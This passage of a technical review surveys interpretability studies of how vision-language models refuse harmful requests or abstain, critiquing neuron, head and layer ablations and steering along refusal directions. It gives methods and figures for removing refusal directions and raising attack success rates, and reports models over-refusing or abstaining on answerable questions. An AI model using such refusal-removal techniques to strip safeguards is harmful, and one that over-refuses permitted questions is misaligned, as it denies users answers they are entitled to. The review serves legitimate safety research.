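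Li and colleagues conclude that these neurons respond to surface features of the pictures used to find them, rather than to harm in general. One source, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures, so its visual style could easily have influenced the search. They acknowledge that a more varied collection would strengthen their claim.

When a harmful picture comes with a neutral question, switching off the visual neurons often raises the refusal rate. In Qwen3-VL-2B it rises from 56% to 80%, so the neurons' role can't simply be to trigger refusal. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) identified attention heads that suppress refusal in text-based reasoning models, and ablating 10% of them more than doubled a probe's refusal score.

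The search found no visual neurons in GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking or Gemma-4-31B. GLM refused only 5.7% of the harmful detection pictures, which left almost no refusals to explain. Gemma refused more than 90% of them by a keyword count, so its result is better evidence that refusal of pictured harm doesn't depend on a few neurons of the kind this search can find.

The method could still have missed some visual mechanisms because it selected neurons by their activity at the final position. A neuron that helps recognize a weapon at the image tokens, or relates the weapon to the question at the query tokens, might show no difference there. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine the vision encoder, the adapter, the movement of information between tokens, or neurons that work only in combination.

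### Whether the neurons control the decision or the wording

To see whether an ablation changes the decision or only the wording, Li and colleagues divided the fall in refusals found by the GPT-4o judge by the fall in replies containing one of their 17 stock phrases:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{fall in judged refusals}}{\text{fall in keyword refusals}}$$

Switching off Gemma-4-31B's text neurons reduced keyword refusals on Do-Not-Answer by 23.5 points and judged refusals by 2.0 points, a ratio of 0.09 (2.0/23.5). This greatly changed how the model phrased its refusals but had almost no effect on how often it refused. The table gives this ratio for six of the ten models, tested on written requests without images.

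| Model | Do-Not-Answer | VISAFE-EVAL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.93 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 0.47 | 1.88 |

On VISAFE-EVAL, the ratios for the ten models range from 0.09 to 1.88. Li and colleagues conclude that the neurons affect the decision itself in the eight models with ratios of 0.37 or more. The evidence is weak for the models at the lower end of that group, because at a ratio of 0.37, keyword refusals fell almost three times as much as actual refusals. The ratio also depends on the requests. The same neurons in Gemma-4-31B seem to control mostly wording on one set of requests and the decision on the other.

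A ratio above one means that judged refusals fell more than keyword refusals. This can happen if the model still apologizes but then gives the harmful information, or if many of its original refusals contained none of the stock phrases. The published ratios compare totals, so researchers would have to compare each reply before and after the ablation to distinguish these cases.

The search probably favoured neurons that control wording, because it selected neurons by their effect on the first-token refusal score. A neuron that makes the model start with "I" instead of "Unfortunately" could be selected without affecting whether the model refuses. The main ablation results avoid part of this problem because GPT-4o judged the complete replies, though Li and colleagues note that a single judge's biases could shift the absolute rates.

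### Five directions for text and fifty for images

Li and colleagues also removed whole directions from the hidden states. They used generalized eigenvalue decomposition, a method that finds and ranks the directions that best separate harmful from safe inputs. They then subtracted the part of each hidden state $h$ that lies along the top $k$ directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$:

$$h' = h - \sum_{i=1}^{k}(h \cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

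They removed the directions in one layer at a time and counted refusals by keyword. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they also removed the same number of random directions as a comparison. The table gives the change in the refusal rate in percentage points, with text directions from layer 12 and visual directions from layer 20. The "difference" columns subtract the effect of the random directions.

| Directions removed | Text | Random | Difference | Visual | Random | Difference |
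|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −4 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −5 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 20 | −6 | −2 | −4 | −37 | −15 | −22 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −4 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

The text effect barely grows after five directions, while the visual effect keeps growing up to fifty. Li and colleagues infer that about five directions capture text safety and that visual safety needs at least fifty.

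The text result only weakly supports this. Removing five directions lowers refusal by only 5 points, whereas switching off the same model's text neurons lowers keyword refusals by 28 points on Do-Not-Answer and judged refusals by 72 on VISAFE-EVAL. These tests used different requests, so the sizes aren't strictly comparable. But an effect that levels off at 5 points may mean the method missed most of the mechanism, or that later layers restored what it removed. The text effects are similarly small in the three Qwen3-VL models, at 2 to 7 points with five directions and 7 to 9 with fifty. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking fits the claim much better, because its refusals fall by 48 points with five directions and 52 with fifty.

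The visual result has a different problem: removing fifty random directions also lowers refusal of pictured harm by 25 points, so much of the growth in the effect as more directions are removed comes from general disruption. Li and colleagues point out that the difference from random directions still grows, from 22 points with five directions to 28 with fifty, but it is already 25 with one. In the only model with this comparison, the first direction therefore accounts for nearly all of the specific effect, and the case for removing fifty is weak.

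The raw visual effect grows more clearly in other models, from 7 to 42 points in Qwen3-VL-2B. Without random directions for comparison, though, we can't tell how much of the growth is specific to harm. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the dimensionality of visual safety from that of visual information in general. Pictures may vary in more ways than short written requests.

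### Attention heads in the early layers

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, located safety in the early layers by switching off attention heads one at a time. For 100 harmful inputs that a model had refused, they measured the angle by which switching off each head rotated the main direction of the final layer's hidden states. They ranked the heads by this angle and excluded those that also ranked high on 100 ordinary questions about pictures. Most of the highest-ranking remaining heads were in the earlier layers.

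They then switched off the top five and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful inputs that the model answers. On inputs the models had previously refused, the rate rose by 59 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67 in MiniGPT-v2-7B. Those inputs were unusual, however, because the three models in the study answered between 91% and 99% of the harmful inputs from MM-SafetyBench before any ablation. The result may therefore be weak evidence about models that refuse most harmful requests.

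Wang and colleagues also counted any reply without a refusal phrase, even nonsense, as a successful attack. This matters because when Zheng and colleagues switched off 32 random heads, the model wrote irrelevant replies and its keyword refusal rate changed substantially. When they instead switched off 32 heads selected by probes trained on very little data, the refusal rate fell by 15% and general ability hardly changed. Wang and colleagues report no comparison with random heads.

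Their ranking may favour early heads because a change in an early layer passes through every later layer and has many chances to alter the final hidden state. A late head that directly raises the probability of "Sorry" might rotate that state less, even if the refusal depends on that head.

### Two ways to switch off a head

The way researchers switch off a head can also change which heads seem important. *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the ranking method, compared two kinds of ablation in text-only models. One makes the head attend equally to every position available to it, so that it adds an average of the input so far. The other shrinks the head's output almost to zero.

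In Llama-2-7b-chat, the two methods' lists of the ten most important heads hardly overlapped. Zhou and colleagues then ablated between one and five of the top heads from each list. Equalizing attention raised the attack success rate by an average of 63 points on one set of harmful requests and 68 on another. Shrinking the outputs raised it by 2 points or less.

They conclude that safety heads matter because they pick out important information from the input, which equal attention prevents. But a head with equal attention still adds something unusual to the hidden state, and this could itself disrupt refusal. Shrinking the head's output comes closer to removing the head, and self-repair may explain why shrinking has so little effect. Wang and colleagues ranked heads using equal attention, so their early heads may partly reflect where this kind of disturbance does the most damage.

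### Whole layers in the middle

In *Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models*, Fu, Lou and colleagues (2026) blocked whole layers. The attack success rate rose most when they blocked layers in the middle of the network (12 to 14 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 16 to 18 in LLaVA-OneVision). A separate model judged whether the replies contained harmful content. A model too damaged to write sensible text should produce few replies judged harmful, so general damage is unlikely to explain the rise.

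The researchers also looked for the layer where LLaVA-OneVision's internal states begin to separate harmful from harmless inputs. Three measures of separation rose from layer 16 and peaked at layer 17, which they interpret as the start of "structured safety encoding". The inputs were 500 jailbreak attempts and 500 ordinary questions from a test of general ability. The two sets differ in style and subject as well as harm, so the peak may partly reflect those other differences.

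Within layers 16 to 18, ablating the feed-forward units raised attack success more than ablating attention. That fits the neuron study, which also searched attention outputs but found most text neurons in the gate branches of middle-layer feed-forward units. The comparison is uneven, though, because Fu and colleagues skipped the feed-forward units completely but left the attention units running with equal weights.

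As a further check, they applied their own safety correction at different depths and measured how many attacks still succeeded. In LLaVA-OneVision, the average attack success rate was 21.7% with the correction in the middle layers and 26.8% with it in the early layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the rates were 11.5% and 12.1%, too close to single out the middle layers.

### Why the locations differ

These studies changed almost everything at once.

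| | Li and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, mostly from 2025 and 2026 | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-v2-7B, Qwen-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-OneVision |
| Component | Single neurons, then all confirmed neurons together | Attention heads | Whole layers, then their feed-forward and attention units |
| Inputs | Harmful requests that most of the models refuse | Rare refusals on MM-SafetyBench | Jailbreak and safety benchmarks |
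| Outcome | Refusal, judged by GPT-4o | Absence of refusal phrases | Harmful content, judged by another model |
| Main location | Middle layers | Early layers | Middle layers |

Some of the disagreement is only about how layers are labelled. Wang and colleagues call their safety layers early, but these include layer 17 in Qwen-VL-7B and layer 13 in two 32-layer models, which is about two fifths of the way up. Fu and colleagues' two locations have different layer numbers, but both are about halfway up their networks.

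The choice of component could explain much of the remaining difference between the studies' findings. A refusal may need attention heads in the early layers to bring together information about harmful words, and feed-forward units in the middle layers to respond to it. Switching off either would then reduce refusal, and each study would have found part of the same process. Blocking a whole layer can't separate these roles, because it removes both the heads and the feed-forward units in that layer.

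Even within one model, the components necessary for refusal could lie at different depths for different inputs. A plainly worded request may trigger refusal from a few words, while a jailbreak attempt with a picture may require the model to work out what the user wants. The models also differ in how often they refuse, and refusals in a model that answers nearly everything may depend on components that matter less in a more cautious one.

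Where refusal appears to be decided could also depend on how it is measured. A late component that makes the model say "Sorry" would look important if refusals are counted by keyword, but not if a judge reads the whole reply. Abstention may involve other layers, since *When Safety Overrides Vision* reports that changes to late-layer states control it.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only model that both Li and colleagues and Fu and colleagues ablated. For this model, Li and colleagues chose text directions from layer 12, which is within the range that Fu and colleagues found by blocking layers. The visual directions come from layer 20, well outside that range. The agreement on layer 12 is modest evidence that the middle layers decide refusal, because removing those text directions changed refusal very little. A better test would ablate heads, neurons and layers in the same model, on the same requests,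 with matched random ablations and the same judge for every reply.

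## Pushing internal states along a refusal direction

In steering, a researcher adds a refusal direction to a model's hidden states while it runs, or subtracts it, and counts how often the model then refuses. Most of the experiments below concern abstention on harmless questions, and only a few concern refusals of harmful content. Steering along a single direction can clearly change how often a model refuses, but it is harder to establish whether the model uses that direction when it isn't being steered.

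### Adding a direction and projecting it out

Let $\hat{r}$ be a refusal direction scaled to a length of one, and $\alpha$ the strength of the push. Researchers mostly use one of these operations on a hidden state $h$:

$$\text{adding: } h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{projecting out: } h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{scaling: } h' = h + \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

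Adding the refusal direction moves every internal state by the same distance. Projecting it out removes each state's component along that direction, so the size of the change depends on the input. Scaling enlarges the existing component.

In the earlier two-number example, the projections onto the refusal direction were 2.8 for the average answered input, 7.8 for the average refused input and 4.8 for the bicycle question. The table shows how each operation changes them.

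| Operation | Answered average | Bicycle question | Refused average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| Add 5 units | 7.8 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| Subtract 5 units | −2.2 | −0.2 | 2.8 |
| Project out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scale with $\alpha = 1$ | 5.6 | 9.6 | 15.6 |

Subtracting 5 units moves the refused average to where the answered average used to be and keeps the gaps between inputs the same. Projecting out the direction sets every input's value along it to zero, which erases those gaps, so later layers can no longer use the direction to tell which inputs were close to refusal. Zero also isn't a neutral value here, because even the average answered input sits at 2.8. Some of the effect could therefore come from the unusual value, as can happen when a researcher sets a neuron to zero.

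Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient to cause refusals, while projecting it out tests whether refusals need it.

### One refusal direction or several

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction mediates refusal in text-only models. Removing it reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. Much of the later work on steering refusal builds on this result.

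In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed 11 directions for different kinds of refusal in three text-only models. Some kinds concerned crime or hate speech, while others concerned requests that were incomplete, exceeded the model's abilities, or assumed it had a body. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Safety refusals resembled one another more than they resembled refusals of incomplete or impossible requests.

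Two directions can have a cosine similarity of 0.5 without sharing a refusal component. Ten of the 11 directions subtract the same average, taken over one pool of harmless requests. If the averages for two groups of refused requests and the harmless group are all equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, so the two directions meet at 60 degrees and their cosine is exactly 0.5. This is true even if the refused groups have nothing in common except that both differ from the harmless requests.

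Joad and colleagues found that adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. They used 200 requests, half of them harmful, chosen so that the unmodified model refused half of each group. As they pushed harder, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together until both were near 100%. The directions differed more in the style of refusal, such as citing a policy or asking for missing information. Geometry may partly explain the similarity in refusal rates, because a push of 10 units along one direction is also a push of 5 units along any other direction that has a cosine of 0.5 with it.

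Projecting a direction out separated the directions better. Without the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in the non-safety categories. A single direction can therefore be enough to produce refusals without being the only one they rely on. These results come from text-only models, but they are a reason not to assume that a vision-language model's abstentions and safety refusals share a direction.

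### Abstention under a cautious instruction

*When Safety Overrides Vision* studies abstention, despite its title. It tests Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B and Phi-3-Vision on 2,000 ordinary picture questions from each of three test sets. VQA-v2 has open questions, GQA has questions about objects and their relations, and POPE has questions about whether an object is present, such as "Is there a fork in the image?"

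Each model answered the questions once under a plain instruction and once under a cautious one, which described the model as a safe assistant and told it to abstain unless the evidence was clearly visible. Under the plain instruction, Qwen and LLaVA never abstained and Phi abstained on 4% to 7% of questions. Under the cautious instruction, Qwen abstained on 28% to 56%, Phi on 36% to 44% and LLaVA on 3% to 13%. The study counted abstentions by searching for phrases such as "not visible" and "cannot determine".

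It then asked whether the models had stopped using the picture when they abstained. For every layer $\ell$, it calculated a visual influence score:

$$V_\ell = z_\ell^{\text{clean}} - z_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$$

$z_\ell^{\text{clean}}$ is the raw score of the reply's first token when the model is given the original picture, and $z_\ell^{\text{corrupt}}$ is that token's raw score when the picture is heavily blurred. The influence score stayed above zero for abstentions as well as answers, and the study concludes that the models can still detect the answer when they decline to give it.

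The score doesn't fully support that conclusion. When a model abstains, its first token is usually a word like "Not", from "Not visible". The score then measures how much the blur changes how likely the model is to say "Not", which reveals little about whether it has detected the fork. A better test would track the score of "Yes", the model's answer to the same question under the plain instruction. The captions of the study's detailed plots also complicate the conclusion, since they describe visual influence as weakening in the deeper layers of Qwen and LLaVA when these models abstain.

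Two measures of certainty hardly differed between answers and abstentions: the gap between the two most likely tokens, and entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The study infers that uncertainty can't fully explain the abstentions. But both measures concern only the next word, and uncertainty about the picture can itself lead the model to assign a high probability to "Not".

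The study also computed an abstention direction for each layer from the model's average internal states when it abstained and when it answered under the cautious instruction. In Qwen, the two groups separated along this direction from the middle layers onwards. They separated less in LLaVA and largely overlapped in Phi.

### Whether the recovered answers are correct

The study calls its next step "projecting away" the direction, but its formula subtracts the whole difference between the average internal state for abstentions and the average for answers. This moves the abstention average to the answer average. The table shows the results under the cautious instruction.

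| Model | Test set | Abstained before steering (%) | Change in correct answers (points) | Change in wrong answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VQA-v2 | 32 | +18 | +5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | GQA | 28 | +10 | +13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 56 | +27 | +30 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | VQA-v2 | 13 | +3 | +1 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | GQA | 3 | +2 | 0 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | POPE | 4 | +5 | −1 |
| Phi-3-Vision | VQA-v2 | 44 | +5 | +6 |
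| Phi-3-Vision | GQA | 40 | +12 | −2 |
| Phi-3-Vision | POPE | 36 | +30 | −4 |

The study concludes that steering restores answers grounded in the picture and describes the increase in wrong answers as modest. Qwen's results on VQA-v2 support this reasonably well, but its results on POPE don't. Abstention there fell from 56% to 1%, and the net gain in answers was 27 points correct and 30 points wrong. POPE's questions have only two possible answers, so someone tossing a coin would do about as well. Before steering, 93% of the answers Qwen chose to give on POPE were correct. (The published percentages after steering add up to 102, but taking the extra two points off the wrong answers would still leave the gain about even.)

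These are net changes, so steering may have recovered more than 27 points of correct answers while spoiling some that Qwen already had right. The cautious instruction may also have made Qwen abstain on the questions it was likely to get wrong, in which case the abstentions were reasonable. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by following each question and checking how often Qwen had answered it correctly under the plain instruction.

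The study adds to the difficulty by counting an answer as grounded if the picture supports it, even if the test set marks it wrong. That makes sense for open questions with several acceptable answers, but on POPE an answer is wrong when it misstates whether an object is present, so the picture contradicts it. Some of the abstentions were also defensible. When asked where the animals in a photograph live, Qwen answered "In the zoo" under the plain instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one.

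Phi's results are the best evidence for the study's claim. On POPE, its correct answers rose by 30 points and its wrong ones fell by 4, so it must have been able to answer many of the questions it had abstained on. Yet Phi's abstentions and answers were the least separated along the direction, so the degree of separation is evidently a poor guide to the effect of steering.

Pushing the other way raised abstention in all nine cases. But in Phi on VQA-v2, it also raised wrong answers by 8 points. Greater caution alone shouldn't do that, so part of the effect may be general disruption. The study reports no comparison with a random direction. It also reports estimating the directions once, from Qwen on VQA-v2, and reusing them in other settings. If those settings include the other two models, the results are hard to interpret, because separately trained models don't share a coordinate system.

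### Random and shuffled directions

Suresh and colleagues did include such comparisons. They used 900 questions that their pictures can't answer and added an abstention direction to the internal states of three models. They chose the layer and strength on separate examples, then kept both fixed while they varied the prompt. The seven prompts were the question alone and the question with one of three instructions placed before or after it.

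Refusals rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, and 20 of the 21 confidence intervals excluded zero. Two of the prompts were also tested with two controls, a random direction of equal length and the shuffled-label direction described earlier. The table gives the change in the refusal rate in percentage points. The control effects are calculated from the published differences.

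| Model | Prompt | Real direction | Random direction | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | Question only | +8.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-2B | Evidence instruction first | +8.3 | −3.6 | −1.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | Question only | +4.4 | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| InternVL3-8B | Evidence instruction first | +3.9 | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Question only | +5.2 | −0.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Evidence instruction first | +9.7 | −1.9 | −0.7 |

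Neither control raised refusals in any row, so the effect comes from the particular direction and not from disturbing the model. The shuffled control is the stricter test because it comes from the same examples and could have picked up anything typical of them. However, each model had only one control direction of each kind, which is too few to show how much the effects of random directions vary.

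Steering didn't make the models refuse everything. They declined none of 704 requests to describe a picture, and accuracy on MMMU changed by less than half a point. But requests to describe a picture are clearly answerable, so the lack of refusals there doesn't rule out extra abstentions on difficult questions that do have answers.

The models cited a lack of visual evidence in 43% to 82% of the new refusals, depending on the model and prompt. They newly refused at most 1.1% of the questions on safety grounds. The abstention direction therefore did not act as a general switch for refusal, which fits the evidence that text-only models have several refusal directions.

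In InternVL3-8B, steering raised the refusal rate by 4.4 points, compared with 38.9 for the evidence instruction. Supervised fine-tuning had an even larger effect, raising Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 34.7% to 94.9%, but up to 18% of that model's replies then mixed refusal with an attempted answer. The steering direction may capture only part of what an instruction changes, or a stronger push might have done more. Suresh and colleagues caution that steering doesn't show how the unmodified model decides whether to refuse.

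### Steering selected features

The average difference between two groups can mix many things together. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$\hat{h} = \sum_j a_j\,d_j + b$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction that researchers call a feature, $a_j$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. For any given state, most $a_j$ are zero.

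Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, used a dictionary of 32,768 features for LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B. They built multiple-choice questions with "Unanswerable" as one option, and looked for features that were more active when the model correctly chose it than when it correctly answered an answerable question. They then added the top three abstention features to the states of all the prompt's tokens, including the image tokens, and subtracted the top three features associated with answering. A gate made the push stronger when the abstention features were already active:

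$$g(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u(x) - \tau)/T}}$$

Here $u(x)$ is the average activity of the abstention features at the final position, $\tau$ is the midpoint between its usual values for the two kinds of question, and $T$ sets how sharply the gate opens.

Steering raised correct abstentions from 33.2% to 50.3% on UNK-VQA, a test set of answerable and unanswerable questions, but lowered correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. The harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low, rose from 35.2 to 38.7. Steering with randomly chosen features gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6. Prompting the model to abstain when necessary produced 93.8% correct abstentions but only 6.1% correct answers, so steering was much more selective.

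The gain depended on why a question had no answer. Another test set, MM-UPD, pairs each unanswerable question with an answerable version, and a model gets credit only if it handles both correctly.

| Why the question is unanswerable | No steering (%) | Steering (%) | Best method using the model's confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2 | 45.5 | 49.4 |
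| The question doesn't fit the picture | 53.4 | 57.6 | 54.9 |

The methods in the last column reject an answer when a measure of the model's confidence falls below a threshold. They do better than steering in the first two rows. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single signal governs abstention. Their features came partly from questions paired with the wrong picture, which may be why steering does best on that kind of mismatch.

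### Text directions applied to pictures and video

The main question for safety refusals is whether a direction learned from text also works on images. D'Incà and colleagues tested this by steering models as they captioned safe and unsafe images. They first scaled each hidden state's existing component along the text direction. In most layers, this caused more refusals for unsafe images than for safe ones, but in one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the model also refused 96.4% of the safe images. The cause was the offset described earlier, in which adding any image moves the hidden states towards refusal.

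The full method first subtracts the average state for plain coloured images. It then steers only the inputs that still lean towards refusal, by no more than the distance to the nearer of the two text averages. It chooses the layer using text examples and the average for the coloured images, so it needs no harmful images.

| Model | Safe images refused (%) | Unsafe images refused (%) | MMMU accuracy (%) |
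|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1 → 1.3 | 18.2 → 43.3 | 39.8 → 39.8 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.1 → 7.3 | 0.2 → 68.1 | 50.1 → 50.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.5 → 10.3 | 11.2 → 70.4 | 51.3 → 51.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.1 → 2.2 | 14.2 → 78.5 | 50.8 → 50.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.1 → 0.6 | 22.9 → 51.1 | 50.8 → 38.2 |

The direction transfers to images in all five models. Without the correction for the image's presence, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the safe images, so the correction is essential for that model. The method also raised refusals when unsafe videos came with harmless-sounding prompts, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL-8B but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5-8B. Qwen3.5-9B lost 12.6 points on MMMU, which is a serious drawback, although D'Incà and colleagues describe that model's over-refusal as modest.

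This is good evidence that the later layers can turn the same direction into a refusal whether the input is text or an image. It fits the neuron study by Li and colleagues, in which switching off neurons found with written requests also reduced refusals of harmful images. It is weaker evidence that the models normally use the direction for images, since they refused at most 23% of unsafe images before steering.

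The method also measures how far each internal state lies along the refusal direction and pushes only those that lie far enough. The measurement, like a probe, shows that information about harm is present, and the push shows that the model can be made to refuse. Together they would produce selective refusals even in a model that never connected harm to refusal on its own.

### Refusing by subject

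In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made models refuse questions based on their subject rather than their harmfulness. For example, a model might have to answer biology questions and refuse all others. They tested four models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, on science and university-level questions with pictures.

Telling these models in the prompt to refuse other subjects rarely worked, so there were few real refusals from which to compute a direction. Yang and colleagues instead appended a refusal opening such as "Sorry," to each question and measured how the hidden states changed. They then trained a small network to produce that change for questions outside the permitted subject and to leave the rest alone. One term in its training penalizes overlap between the average changes $\Delta_{\text{out}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{in}}$ that it makes to questions outside and inside the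 subject:

$$L_{\text{ortho}} = \left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{out}} \cdot \Delta_{\text{in}}}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{out}} \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_{\text{in}} \rVert}\right)^2$$

The term is zero when the two changes are at right angles. With it, the models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of the questions they were meant to refuse and at most 10.5% of the permitted questions, according to human raters. Without it, LLaVA-1.5-7B also refused 80.5% to 100% of the permitted questions, because the network had learned to push everything towards refusal.

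### Why a working direction may not be where refusal is decided

The subject experiment shows most clearly why steering can't locate a decision by itself. In the biology test, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B refused none of the questions, so the researchers created a decision to refuse other subjects rather than finding an existing one. They took the direction from states in which the refusal had already begun, and pushing the model into such a state was enough to make it continue refusing.

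A large push along a direction can change refusal far more than the direction does in normal runs. Suppose the probability of refusal rises by 0.1 for every unit that a state moves along some direction. If ordinary inputs differ by only 0.2 units along it, the direction accounts for a difference of about 0.02 in normal runs, but a push of 6 units would raise the probability by 0.6. The push should therefore be no larger than the differences that occur naturally. *When Safety Overrides Vision* meets this condition on average because it subtracts exactly the difference between the two groups.

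Even a push of natural size doesn't show where the model decides whether to refuse. The states of refused and answered inputs may differ along a direction because an earlier layer has already determined the outcome and the direction carries that result to later layers. Pushing along the direction would then change the reply by altering the result after the decision was made.

### Late layers and closeness to the output

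*When Safety Overrides Vision* also steered one layer at a time. Steering early layers had little effect on abstention, while steering later ones had much more. The paper concludes that late layers control whether the model abstains. This seems to conflict with the ablation studies, which found components necessary for safety refusal in early and middle layers. But those studies concerned a different kind of refusal, and there are reasons to expect steering to have more effect in late layers regardless of where the decision forms.

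One is that late layers are close to the choice of words. Leaving out normalization, a push of $\alpha\hat{r}$ after the last layer changes the raw scores from the output matrix $E$ to

$$E(h + \alpha\,\hat{r}) = E\,h + \alpha\,E\,\hat{r}$$

The second term is the same for every input, so steering the last layer gives each word in the vocabulary a fixed bonus or penalty. If the direction favours "Not" over "Yes", more replies will begin with "Not", even though nothing the model has computed about the picture has changed.

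Hasanov and colleagues tested such a bonus directly by adding a constant to the raw score of the abstention option. On UNK-VQA, the best constant gave a harmonic mean of 38.0, close to the 38.7 they got by steering features. This slightly overstates how well the bonus works, because the constant they had chosen in advance gave 36.3. On questions that didn't fit the picture, the bonus got at most 45.5% of pairs correct, compared with 57.6% for steering. So steering can do more than favour a word, but on some tests a bonus gives most of the same benefit without changing the hidden states.

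The size of the push can also differ between layers. *When Safety Overrides Vision* subtracts the full difference between abstentions and answers, and in Qwen this difference grows along the direction in later layers, so those layers receive a larger push. Later layers may also dilute or compensate for a push made in an early layer. A weak effect from pushing an early layer therefore doesn't show that the layer plays no part in the decision.

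Steering may seem to change a model's decision when it has changed only the first word of the reply. During generation, D'Incà and colleagues steer only at the first token, because it largely determines the rest. A useful control would be to leave the hidden states alone and start the reply with the word that steering produced. If a model shown the bicycle lock refuses as often after being given "Sorry" as it does after steering, the change in the first word could explain steering's whole effect. If steering leads to more refusals than the word alone, it has changed something else that the rest of the reply depends on.
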